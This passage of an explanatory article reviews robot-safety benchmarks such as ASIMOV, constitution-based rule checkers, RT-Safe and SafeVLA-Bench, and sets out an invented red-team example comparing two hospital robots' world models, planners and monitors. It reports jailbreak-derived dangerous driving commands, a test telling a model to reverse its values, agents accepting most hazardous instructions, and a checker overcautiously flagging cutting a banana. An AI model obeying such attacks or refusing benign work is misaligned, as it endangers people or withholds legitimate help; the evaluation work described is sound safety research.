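5. Have people vote on which instructions are undesirable.

The context matters because the same action can be right for one robot and wrong for another. A demolition robot may need to pick up a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing a dining table shouldn't pick one up.

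A second part of the benchmark uses text alone and draws on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one example, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and must decide whether to put up warning signs. A third part contains ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

The collection has nearly three million instructions but only 1,140 human labels. Many instructions in the generated image set can also be judged without the picture, a problem familiar from VLSBench. Sermanet and colleagues therefore added 159 instructions by hand, such as "Place finger under this", where the answer depends on the picture.

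They also tested whether written rules, which they call a constitution, would improve a model's judgements. A language model generated rules from the dangerous scenes, then repeatedly looked for cases where a rule gave the wrong answer and amended that rule. To see how much the rules contributed, the researchers also told the model, in one version of the test, to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people.

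| Rules | Ordinary prompt | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% averages both conditions, so it isn't comparable with the 83.6% for the model without rules. Under ordinary conditions, the best rules improved agreement by 4.1 points. This comparison is also imperfect, because the model without rules judged whether an instruction was undesirable, while the others judged whether it broke a rule. The best constitution is about 298,000 characters long, which would slow down a robot that had to process it before acting.

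In a smaller test, the researchers took seven dangerous driving commands from earlier successful attacks on a robot's language model. With some of the constitutions, a second model that checked the commands flagged all seven. However, the test included no safe commands, so a checker that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. In a live demonstration, one checker flagged cutting a banana, giving the banana's fragility as the reason.

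### From a correct judgement to a safe action

ASIMOV tests whether a model can judge if an instruction is undesirable. A robot must also notice the hazard without being asked, choose a suitable action, start in time and carry the action out properly, and a correct answer on ASIMOV does not show that it can do any of these.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which comes somewhat closer to testing actions. One part has 164 pairs of an image and a physical constraint on a particular robot. The model answers by pointing to places in the image, and it violates the constraint if any point falls inside the box around a forbidden object. According to *ARC* (2026), every major frontier model in the original tests violated at least 30% of the constraints, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Those models are no longer current. A model that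 pointed at nothing would also get a perfect score on this measure.

Recognising a hazard often doesn't lead to a safe plan. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in simulated homes. In AGENTSAFE, models with strong perception still rejected almost no hazardous instructions. In SafeAgentBench, agents rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. IS-Bench checks whether an agent takes precautions in the right order, for example before a dangerous step instead of after it. Prompting agents to reason about safety improved their safety on IS-Bench, but they completed fewer tasks.

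These interactive tests are more realistic but harder to interpret. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) criticises IS-Bench for combining perception and planning, so that a model can't be evaluated purely as a hazard detector. *HomeSafe-Bench* instead tests whether models can spot unsafe robot actions in video. Both kinds of test seem necessary, because a detector test can't show how the robot would respond to a warning.

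Timing adds another problem, because a decision that was correct for the scene the model saw can be dangerous by the time the robot acts on it. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) placed eight vision-language models in a simulated city that kept running while the models reasoned. The models completed many of their tasks, but in the hardest setting only 0.7% of episodes passed without a safety event.

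A robot can complete its task and still violate a safety condition along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tracks how close a robot comes to breaking each safety condition throughout a run. In one successful run, the contact force spiked and returned to normal within a single control step. In another, the robot displaced a nearby object and left it there. A judge who saw only the final frame would miss the spike and could notice the displaced object only by knowing where it had been.

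Google DeepMind doesn't present its models' own judgements as sufficient protection. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's robots are designed to stop when a person enters their working area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The ER 2 card reports gains on safety benchmarks, yet Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport. For an earlier model that controls robots directly, the *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* lists new jailbreaking techniques as a misuse risk. It recommends combining the model with a separate reasoning model and low-level controllers that limit force and prevent collisions.

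### Why one success rate isn't enough

Wang and colleagues divide evidence about the safety of world models into four levels. Model-level evidence concerns whether predictions are right, and planning-level evidence concerns whether the system chooses a safe plan. Behaviour-level evidence comes from what happens when the system acts. Operational evidence concerns monitoring, intervention, recovery and updates over time.

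Suppose a red team tests two versions of the hospital robot in the same 1,000 simulated corridors, each with an obstacle that the robot can't see at first. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What happened | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| World model left out the obstacle | 200 | 100 |
| Planner chose a route through the obstacle | 60 | 80 |
| Monitor stopped the robot in time | 40 | 30 |
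| Robot hit the obstacle | 20 | 50 |

Robot B's world model makes half as many errors as Robot A's, but Robot B has two and a half times as many collisions. Its planner might search more plans and so find more of the remaining errors, and its monitor stops only 30 of the 80 dangerous plans. A developer who compared only the world models would therefore choose the robot that is more dangerous to a patient in the corridor.

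Robot A's failure rate is 20% for predictions, 6% for plans and 2% for collisions. Its monitor's failure rate is 33%, calculated from only the 60 dangerous plans, a different denominator from the other three rates. All four rates are correct, but they measure different kinds of failure.

The search method changes the number too. If an attacker may try 60 independently chosen corridors and needs only one collision, the success rate against Robot A is

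1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70%

Huang and colleagues counted successes in a similar way, which is one reason their rates are so high. In normal use, though, a hidden obstacle might appear on only one trip in 500. Robot A would then have about one such collision in 25,000 trips. A red team's success rate is useful for finding weaknesses, but Wang and colleagues warn against presenting it as the rate at which harm occurs naturally.

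They also recommend reporting how far an attack got. Changing a few pixels in a predicted video isn't a successful attack on a robot if the planner chooses the same route. A test should record whether the attack changed the prediction, the plan, the action or the physical outcome, and whether the effect survived an update.

One way to connect predictions with plans is to run the same candidate plans in the world model and in an independent simulator. The proposed measure is selection regret:

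U(τ*) − U(τ̂)

Here τ̂ is the plan that the world model ranks highest, τ* is the best feasible plan, and U is each plan's value in the independent simulator. In the earlier drip-stand example, the true cost was 46 for driving straight on and 9 for the detour, so the regret was 37. This measure ignores prediction errors that don't affect the choice. But it can't reveal a danger that the simulator also leaves out, or a safe plan that the planner never evaluated.

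### What closed-loop tests have measured

Most existing tests cover only some of the steps from prediction to harm. OccWorld's evaluation scored its occupancy predictions and planned routes, but no car drove the routes. SafeBench runs driving systems through dangerous scenarios and records collisions, though the results don't show which prediction, if any, caused them. Domberg and Schildbach's quadcopter experiment tested detection but not recovery.

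Wang and colleagues found no resource that measures all the links together under one definition of harm. Such a test would have to check the latent state, compare the predicted results of alternative actions, record physical outcomes and time each intervention. It would also have to repeat these steps after updates and check that developers could restore an earlier version.

The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, published after the survey, covers more of the path than most because its measurements connect information missing from the planner's latent state to the ball's collisions. But it didn't test successive versions of the system, and Wang and colleagues consider the lack of such testing the largest gap at the operational level.
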